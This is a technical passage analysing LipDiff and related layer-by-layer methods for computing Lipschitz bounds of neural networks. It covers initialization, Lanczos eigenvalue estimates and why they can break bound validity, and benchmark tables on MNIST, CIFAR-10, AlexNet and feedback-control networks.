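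In theory, subgradient methods need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, while interior-point methods need on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about a hundred times as many subgradient steps, but only a fixed number of extra interior-point steps. Wang and colleagues argue that an error of 0.1 or 0.01 is usually good enough for a Lipschitz bound, so the time and memory each step needs matter more than the number of steps. LipDiff took about 1.4 seconds per step on the CIFAR-10 network, whereas the interior-point solver ran out of memory on the smaller convolutional network.

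The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate holds for plain subgradient steps of suitable size, but Wang and colleagues do not prove it for their Adam schedule. The rate also leaves out a factor that grows with the square of the loss's steepness, and a large penalty weight makes the loss steeper. Dathathri and colleagues offer some evidence that first-order steps can still get close to the optimum in practice. On ten MNIST examples, after up to 15,000 steps each, their bounds differed from an interior-point solver's by 0.10 on average. The solver's bounds were on average 0.80 above the worst case that an attack found.

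### Starting from the norm product

LipDiff starts from a feasible point whose bound equals the norm product. For one hidden layer, set $\lambda=0$ and give every neuron the same multiplier $t$. The cross term in the quadratic form then satisfies

$$2t\,\Delta z^\top W\Delta x\;\le\; t\|\Delta z\|^2+t\|W\|^2\|\Delta x\|^2 ,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value. Choosing $\gamma=t\|W\|^2$ cancels the last term. Of the $-2t\|\Delta z\|^2$ in the quadratic form, $-t\|\Delta z\|^2$ remains, and this has to offset the output term $2v\Delta z$. Since $2v\Delta z-t\|\Delta z\|^2$ is never more than $\|v\|^2/t$, the point is feasible if

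$$\zeta=t\|W\|^2+\frac{\|v\|^2}{t}.$$

The smallest such $\zeta$ comes from $t=\|v\|/\|W\|$. The starting values are therefore

$$\tau_i=\frac{\|v\|}{\|W\|},\qquad \gamma=\|v\|\,\|W\|,\qquad \zeta=2\|v\|\,\|W\| ,$$

and half of $\zeta$ is the norm product.

For the network that computes $|x|$, $W$ and $v$ both have norm √2, so LipDiff starts at $\tau=(1,1)$, $\gamma=2$ and $\zeta=4$, with a bound of 2. The largest eigenvalue of $C$ there is −0.586, which leaves room for improvement because the directions that $W$ and $v$ stretch most are not aligned. Lowering $\zeta$ alone can reduce the bound to 1.5. Reaching the optimum of 1 also requires lowering $\gamma$ to 1.

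The same argument works layer by layer in deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the second layer's multipliers start at $c=\|v\|/(\|W^{(0)}\|\|W^{(1)}\|)$ and the first layer's at $c\,\|W^{(1)}\|^2$. For several outputs and one hidden layer, the start is $\tau_i=\|V\|^2$ and $\gamma=\zeta=\|V\|^2\|W\|^2$. (The paper's appendix prints $\|V\|$ for $\tau_i$ in this case, which is not feasible unless $\|V\|=1$. Its formulas for deeper networks have the square.)

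Wang and colleagues tested the start and the two other aids, Lanczos estimates and sparse products, by replacing one at a time. Each entry is the bound for a single class score, with the running time in brackets:

| Network | LipDiff | Random start | Exact eigenvalues | Dense products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.90 (29 s) | 5.89 (29 s) | 4.86 (19 s) | 4.96 (12 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 14.76 (179 s) | 2,201.66 (187 s) | 13.08 (559 s) | 14.66 (185 s) |
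| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 14.82 (2,777 s) | 1,731.82 (2,723 s) | 18.52 (36,000 s) | 16.12 (25,126 s) |

The starting point made by far the largest difference. Starting from random values, LipDiff still improved on the fully connected network's norm product of 9.31. On the MNIST convolutional network, it reached a valid bound of 2,201.66, about 89 times that network's norm product. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of converging from a bad starting point when there are many variables.

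### Lanczos estimates and sparse products

The loss needs only the largest eigenvalue of $C$, which the Lanczos method can estimate without a full eigendecomposition. The method starts from a vector $b$ and, in $l$ steps, builds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as $b, Cb, C^2b,\dots,C^{l-1}b$. Each step needs one new product with $C$. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the matrix $Q^\top CQ$ is $l \times l$, and its largest eigenvalue is the estimate. Repeated multiplication by $C$ amplifies the directions with extreme eigenvalues, so the estimate is often good even when $l$ is far smaller than the size of $C$. For CIFAR-10, LipDiff reduced a matrix with 22,529 rows to one with 50.

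On the MNIST convolutional network, Lanczos cut the running time from 559 to 179 seconds, although the version with exact eigenvalues found a better bound. On CIFAR-10, the exact version reached the ten-hour limit with a worse bound than Lanczos. On the small fully connected network, Lanczos saved significant time only with dense products. With sparse products it took 29 seconds, compared with 19 for exact eigenvalues. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that Lanczos always saves significant time.

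Sparse products skip the zeros in $C$, which cut the CIFAR-10 run from 25,126 to 2,777 seconds. On the fully connected network, they more than doubled the time, probably because more than a third of the entries in its small $C$ are non-zero and skipping the rest saves little.

Sparse and dense products should give the same result up to rounding, so the difference between 14.82 and 16.12 on CIFAR-10 must have another cause, perhaps the starting vectors for Lanczos or the tuning. Without repeated runs, small differences between the bounds in the table are weak evidence of which version is better.

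The published code does not save memory with either technique. It also keeps the full matrix to compute exact eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, LipDiff used 60 gigabytes, while the exact version used 51. Dathathri and colleagues used automatic differentiation to compute the products during optimisation without storing the matrix. Their memory use in that phase grows in proportion to the number of neurons times the number of Lanczos steps.

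### Why a Lanczos estimate can break the bound

Wang and colleagues state that any value LipDiff returns is a valid upper bound. The shift proof supports this only if the loss uses the exact largest eigenvalue or an overestimate. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of $u^\top Cu$ over all unit vectors $u$. Lanczos takes the maximum over a smaller set, so apart from rounding, its estimate can be too low but not too high. The loss can then be too low by the eigenvalue error times the penalty weight.

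At the infeasible point considered earlier for $|x|$, with $\zeta=1.5$ and $\gamma=0.75$, the largest eigenvalue is 0.1712 and the bound is 1.092. A single Lanczos step from the vector $(1,0,0.32,0.32)$ estimates this eigenvalue as 0.10. The loss is then $1.5+4\times0.10=1.9$, so the supposed bound is 0.95, which is below the true Lipschitz constant of 1. A second step would give the exact eigenvalue in this small example.

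If the penalty weight is in the thousands, as in the earlier three-layer example, a tiny eigenvalue error can make the supposed bound far too low. Minimising the estimated loss may make this worse, because it tends to select points where the estimate is too low.

The pseudocode returns this estimated loss, so its output is not guaranteed to be valid. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues recomputed the reported values with exact eigenvalues, except for the convolutional part of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. There, $C$ has 140,609 rows, and they relied on an estimate from 9,200 Lanczos steps.

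Dathathri and colleagues had followed the same procedure, using Lanczos for the optimisation steps and a full eigendecomposition for every bound they reported. With their loss, any non-negative variables can also be shifted to a feasible point, so the final bounds are valid even if the optimisation stops early. On one CIFAR-10 network, an exact decomposition took about 5 minutes, while 200 Lanczos steps took 0.1 seconds. Their CIFAR-10 runs allowed up to 150,000 iterations, which would have taken about 17 months with an exact decomposition at every step.

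They also measured the error on that network, where the bounds from Lanczos and from exact eigenvalues differed by 0.14 on average. They considered this small next to the average gap of 0.60 between their certified bounds and the worst cases that attacks found, but it is almost a quarter of that gap. Wang and colleagues ran LipDiff with at most 50 Lanczos steps on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and do not report the corresponding error.

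### What a rigorous final check needs

A rigorous check needs a number $\mu\ge 0$ that is provably at least $\lambda_{\max}(C)$. The shift then works with $\mu$ in place of the eigenvalue, so half of $\zeta$ plus the penalty weight times $\mu$ is a valid bound. One way to get $\mu$ is to compute an exact eigendecomposition and add a small margin for rounding error. The largest singular values in the penalty weight must not be underestimated either, because underestimates could make the redundant constraints exclude changes that the network can produce.

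Another option is to guess $\mu$ slightly above the Lanczos estimate and attempt a Cholesky factorisation of $\mu I-C$, which succeeds only if all its eigenvalues are positive, up to rounding. In the $|x|$ example, $\mu=0.10$ fails and $\mu=0.18$ succeeds, giving a bound of 1.11. The factorisation takes less work than finding all the eigenvalues and can exploit the zeros in $C$, although for a wide network the factors may still be large.

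For matrices too large for either check, Dathathri and colleagues point to error bounds for Lanczos that hold with high probability. These would give a bound with a small, known chance of failure. Checking that the estimated eigenvector $u$ nearly satisfies $Cu=\theta u$ is not enough, because this shows only that some eigenvalue lies near the estimate $\theta$, and a larger one may exist.

Jansson, Chaykin and Keil also give a general way to correct an SDP solution that slightly violates its matrix constraint. As *Improving ADMMs for Solving Doubly Nonnegative Programs through Dual Factorization* (2019) explains, it adjusts the objective by the sum of all eigenvalues of the wrong sign, times an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of an optimal $X$. LipDiff's trace cap could serve as that upper bound, but the correction would then be at least as large as LipDiff's penalty, which counts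 only the worst eigenvalue. The correction would therefore help only with a tighter limit on $X$.

Some applications need a feasible point as well as a bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses LipDiff to find multipliers for a network that controls a physical system, then inserts them into a smaller SDP that bounds how strongly disturbances affect the whole system. The paper's theorem requires the multipliers to satisfy a strict matrix inequality. LipDiff's final variables may violate it even when the loss is a valid bound, so a user would first have to apply the shift, with a little extra slack.

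### Keeping the best value

Wang and colleagues say that LipDiff is guaranteed to improve on the norm product, but the starting point ensures only that the first value is no worse, and subgradient steps can raise the loss. At the same infeasible point for $|x|$, the largest eigenvalue occurs twice, and the subgradient depends on which eigenvector the program uses. If it uses the one with $q_0=0$, a plain subgradient step of size 0.01 lowers $\zeta$ to 1.49 but raises the other eigenvalue, and the bound worsens from 1.092 to 1.171. A shorter step in this direction would also raise the loss.

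The pseudocode returns the last loss, which could be worse than the first. To guarantee a result no worse than the norm product, the program has to save the best point so far, including the start. Dathathri and colleagues' algorithm returns the smallest loss from any iteration. But if those losses are Lanczos estimates, the smallest may be the one with the largest error, so the saved point needs an exact evaluation before it is compared with the norm product. The documentation of their software, jax_verify's *SDP Verification*, lists suitable defaults of 100 Lanczos iterations for the optimisation steps and an evaluation with exact eigenvalues every 1,000 steps.

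## How large the networks and how tight the bounds

Wang and colleagues tested LipDiff on four MNIST classifiers and one CIFAR-10 classifier, bounding the Lipschitz constant of a single class's score in each. For comparison, they solved LipSDP with MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, on a server with 528 GB of memory. LipDiff ran on the same server's graphics cards, which have 80 GB each.

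| Network | Side of $C$ | Norm product | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff, exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 hidden neurons | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s, 170 MB) | 4.90 (29 s, 118 MB) | 4.86 (19 s, 114 MB) |
| MNIST, 512 hidden neurons | 1,297 | 9.27 | 4.87 (215 s, 298 MB) | 4.93 (66 s, 230 MB) | 4.89 (42 s, 192 MB) |
| MNIST, two layers of 512 | 1,809 | 17.29 | 7.43 (649 s, 586 MB) | 7.76 (238 s, 362 MB) | 7.51 (129 s, 284 MB) |
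| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (179 s, 2.6 GB) | 13.08 (559 s, 1.5 GB) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (2,777 s, 60 GB) | 18.52 (36,000 s, 51 GB) |

(Two entries differ from the printed paper. It gives the first network 128 hidden neurons, but the parameter count and the matrix side both match 256. It also labels the third row's memory in gigabytes, and 586 GB would not have fit on the server.)

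On the three networks that MOSEK could handle, LipDiff's bounds were 1 to 4 percent above LipSDP's optimum. With exact eigenvalues, the gap was about 1 percent or less.

MOSEK ran out of memory on both convolutional networks, so there are no LipSDP values to compare with LipDiff's bounds. Those bounds were still 40 percent below the norm product on MNIST and 58 percent below it on CIFAR-10. On the MNIST network, the exact variant reached 13.08, so LipDiff's 14.76 is at least 13 percent above the optimum. It is unknown how far LipDiff's 14.82 on CIFAR-10 is from the LipSDP value, and the exact variant's 18.52 is of little help in estimating it because that run hit the ten-hour limit before it converged.

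### Sampled lower bounds

The length of a network's gradient at any input is a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues computed gradients at 500,000 random inputs for the three fully connected networks, and the largest lengths were 1.57, 1.51 and 2.03. LipSDP's bounds are three to four times as large.

This gap could mean that LipSDP is loose or that the samples missed the inputs where the network is steepest. Wang and colleagues warn that the sample is probably too small to tell, since the cube of possible MNIST images has $2^{784}$ corners. But LipSDP's bound can be far above the true constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks with $d$ hidden neurons whose true constant ranges from 0 to a multiple of $d$ depending only on the biases, which LipSDP ignores.

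### SCS and COSMO

Like LipDiff, the general-purpose solvers SCS and COSMO are first-order alternatives to interior-point methods. They replace Newton steps with alternating steps that each take less computation, and Wang and colleagues tried both on LipSDP.

With up to 2,500 iterations, SCS matched MOSEK's bounds of 4.82 and 4.87 on the two networks with one hidden layer. It took 45 and 84 minutes, compared with about a minute or less for LipDiff, and used more memory than MOSEK. With 50 iterations, it could return zero or infinity. On the network with two hidden layers, it returned 7.38 after almost four hours. This is below MOSEK's 7.43 and may not be a valid bound, because a solver that stops at a slightly infeasible point can return a value below the true optimum. SCS also failed on the MNIST convolutional network.

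COSMO's results matched MOSEK's on matrices with 10 rows, but COSMO did not converge on MNIST networks, whose matrices have about 800 rows. Neither solver guarantees a feasible point when it stops early. LipDiff's bound is valid without one, provided the final eigenvalue is exact.

### How memory grows

Wang and colleagues describe LipDiff's memory use as roughly linear in the number of entries in the matrix, so it grows with the square of the side. The exact variant used 114 MB, 1.5 GB and 51 GB for sides of 1,041, 4,021 and 22,529. Across all five networks, it used between 87 and 114 bytes per entry. At about 100 bytes per entry, a matrix with a side of roughly 28,000 would fill an 80 GB card, and that is not much larger than the matrix for the CIFAR-10 network. A program that never stores $C$ in full could handle larger matrices.

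The comparison with LipSDP is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues caution that the memory figures are not directly comparable because they come from a processor and a graphics card and were measured in different software. On the three networks MOSEK solved, its reported memory grew roughly with the number of entries. If that pattern had continued, the MNIST convolutional network would have needed about 3 GB, but MOSEK ran out of memory on a 528 GB server, so the reported figures probably miss much of the solver's working memory.

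The clearest evidence that LipDiff scales further than MOSEK is that it handled a matrix of side 22,529 on an 80 GB card, while MOSEK failed at 4,021 with more than six times the memory. MOSEK's failure may be partly due to how the modelling software passed it the problem.

### AlexNet

For a test at ImageNet scale, Wang and colleagues used a pretrained AlexNet. They did not bound the whole network at once. Its five convolutional layers come in three separate parts, followed by a classifier with three fully connected layers. They applied LipDiff to the last convolutional part, which has three layers, and to the classifier:

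| Part of AlexNet | Side of $C$ | Norm product | LipDiff | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three convolutional layers | 140,609 | 2,886.73 | 2,354.77 | 18.4% |
| Classifier, one class score | 17,409 | 67.77 | 22.41 | 66.9% |

The full bound is the product of the parts' bounds. The other parts keep their old factors, so the full bound falls to $0.331\times0.816=0.27$ of the norm product, which is the 73 percent reduction that Wang and colleagues report.

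Most of the reduction comes from the classifier, whose matrix is smaller than the CIFAR-10 network's. The convolutional matrix is six times larger on each side than any other in the experiments, and LipDiff's bound for that part is less than a fifth below the norm product. It is unclear whether LipSDP is loose on these layers or LipDiff stopped far from the optimum. The figure of 2,354.77 also relies on a Lanczos estimate, so it is not a proven bound.

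The resulting bound is far too large to certify a prediction. The two improved factors multiply to about 52,800, before counting the first two convolutional layers. Suppose those layers contributed a factor of 1 and the difference between two class scores had the same bound. A lead of 10 points would then guarantee the prediction only against input changes smaller than $10/52{,}800\approx0.0002$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step out of 255 changes the input by 0.004, about twenty times that limit.

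### Bounding one layer at a time

Later methods avoid the large matrix altogether. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE*, published in 2024, process the network layer by layer and keep only matrices the size of a layer. For each hidden layer $k$, they compute a matrix $M_k$ that limits the changes that can reach it:

$$\Delta z^{(k)\top}M_k\,\Delta z^{(k)}\le\|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

At the input, $M_0=I$. To get from one layer to the next, subtract the weighted slope terms of layer $k$, which are non-negative, from the left side of the inequality for layer $k-1$. The result is still at most $\|\Delta x\|^2$. Minimising it over the unknown change $\Delta z^{(k-1)}$ gives

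$$M_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW^{(k-1)}M_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}\Lambda_k .$$

After the last hidden layer $d$, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $VM_d^{-1}V^\top$, where $V$ contains the output weights. Any multipliers that keep every $M_k$ positive definite give a valid bound, and the best choice gives LipSDP's optimum. The methods differ only in how they choose the multipliers.

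At each layer, ECLipsE solves a small SDP for the multipliers that give the smallest bound on $\|W^{(k)}\Delta z^{(k)}\|$, the change that enters the next layer. With one hidden layer, this is the same as LipSDP. In deeper networks, the choice is greedy because ECLipsE never revises an early layer's multipliers when it reaches later layers, so its final bound can be looser than LipSDP's.

ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier and computes it with a formula instead of solving an SDP. The multiplier is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma_k=W^{(k-1)}M_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}$. For the two-neuron network that computes $|x|$, this gives multipliers of 1/2 and a bound of √2, which lies between the LipSDP bound of 1 and the norm-product bound of 2.

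For $n$ layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the computation grows as $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. On a random network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, LipSDP gave a bound of 137.0 in 499 seconds, ECLipsE gave 137.4 in 28 seconds, and ECLipsE-Fast gave 191.7 in 0.04 seconds. The norm product was 260.8. ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes on a wider network, with 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast finished in 16 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer, but its bound was only 9 percent below the norm product.

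Syed and Hu kept the recursion and looked for better formulas. Their starting point is that the multipliers are valid whenever $\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ is positive definite, which leaves many choices:

- ECLipsE-SN multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's value by a constant $c$ between 0 and 2. For $|x|$, $c=1.3$ lowers the bound from 1.41 to 1.24, and values near 2 bring it close to 1.
- ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, $c$ divided by the sum of the absolute values in its row of $\Gamma_k$. This avoids computing any eigenvalues during the recursion.
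- ECLipsE-GCS rescales $\Gamma_k$ before summing the rows.
- ECLipsE-Shift subtracts a diagonal matrix from $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ before computing the largest eigenvalue, then adds it back.

No formula gave the tightest bound on every network. ECLipsE-Shift was tightest on four MNIST networks, with bounds 3 to 8 percent below those of ECLipsE-Fast, while ECLipsE-GC was tightest on deep random networks. Since every formula gives a valid bound, Syed and Hu suggest computing them all and keeping the smallest. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the norm product gave a bound of 95.3, ECLipsE-Fast 74.6 and ECLipsE-GC 67.6. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE gave 57.7 on what appears to be the same network, but took three minutes.

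Kuang and colleagues show that the norm product is easy to improve. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the norm product but not the network's function. On a three-layer MNIST network, searching for the best scaling cut the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE took almost five minutes to reach 17.88, so rescaling gave more than half of that reduction. LipDiff's reductions of 40 to 73 percent are measured against the norm product without rescaling, and would probably be smaller against a rescaled one.

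Certifying one prediction requires a bound only near its input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the layer-by-layer method to this case. At each layer, it bounds the range of values that each neuron can receive from inputs within a given distance of the original. If a ReLU neuron's range does not include zero, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1, which tightens the Lipschitz bound. Unlike LipSDP and LipDiff, this method uses the biases.

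### A test that went badly for LipDiff

Xu and Sivaranjani also ran LipDiff on their random networks, using two graphics cards of the type Wang and colleagues used. With 80 neurons per layer, LipDiff's bound was 1.7 times the norm product at 20 layers, 156 times at 30 and 19 times at 75. At 100 layers, LipDiff did not finish within 15 minutes. On a network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, the bound was 2.6 million times the norm product.

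These runs must have started somewhere other than the norm product or returned a later, worse point. Xu and Sivaranjani do not state their starting point, but the results resemble those Wang and colleagues got from random starts.

Depth may have made the problem worse by increasing the penalty weight. Xu and Sivaranjani scaled each weight matrix to a norm between 0.4 and 1.8. Ten matrices in a row with norm 1.8 would multiply a later neuron's contribution to the penalty weight by $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000.

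### Networks in feedback systems

LipDiff did much better in September 2026, when Wang, Seiler and colleagues tested it on networks in feedback loops with physical systems. These tests are not an independent check of LipDiff, because Bin Hu co-authored both. He also co-authored the closed-form bounds with Syed.

The test results are closed-loop gains, not Lipschitz constants. The gain limits how much the system's output over time can change when a disturbance changes, so a smaller proven gain is better. The small-gain test is the simplest way to prove a gain, and it uses only a Lipschitz bound for the network. Wang, Seiler and colleagues also propose an alternating method that repeatedly adjusts the multipliers used to derive that bound to suit the physical system.

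They ran both on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, using networks with 50 neurons per layer. These are the gains for their first example, a system with a single state variable. Each depth is a different network, so only values in the same column are comparable:

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain, LipDiff | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.35 | out of memory |
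| Small-gain, ECLipsE | 7.86 | 7.39 | 7.67 | over 1 hour |
| Small-gain, ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 8.11 | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| Alternating, LipDiff | 6.51 | 6.46 | 6.49 | out of memory |
| Alternating, ECLipsE-GC | 7.75 | 7.03 | 7.88 | 6.92 |
| Full SDP | 6.48 | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory |

LipDiff gave the lowest small-gain results at every depth up to 100 layers. At 100 layers it led ECLipsE by 4 percent, and ECLipsE-GC was the best of the closed-form bounds. The order was the same in a second example with five state variables, where the small-gain results at 100 layers were 9.72 for LipDiff, 10.81 for ECLipsE and 11.40 for ECLipsE-GC. In the first example, LipDiff with the alternating method came within 1 percent of the full SDP wherever the full SDP could run.

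At 5,000 layers, the network has 250,000 neurons, and LipDiff's matrix would have more than 60 billion entries, compared with about 25 million at 100 layers. The closed-form bounds could still be computed because computing them requires storing only a few layer-sized matrices at a time.

The last test simulated one spacecraft docking with another. A standard linear controller steered the spacecraft, with corrections from a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the thrusters could be up to 5 percent stronger or weaker than commanded. The full SDP gave an upper bound of 1.15 on the gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's relative position and velocity. The small-gain test gave 1.79 with LipDiff, 1.96 with ECLipsE and 2.01 with the best closed-form bound. The alternating method lowered these to 1.23, 1.38 and 1.45.
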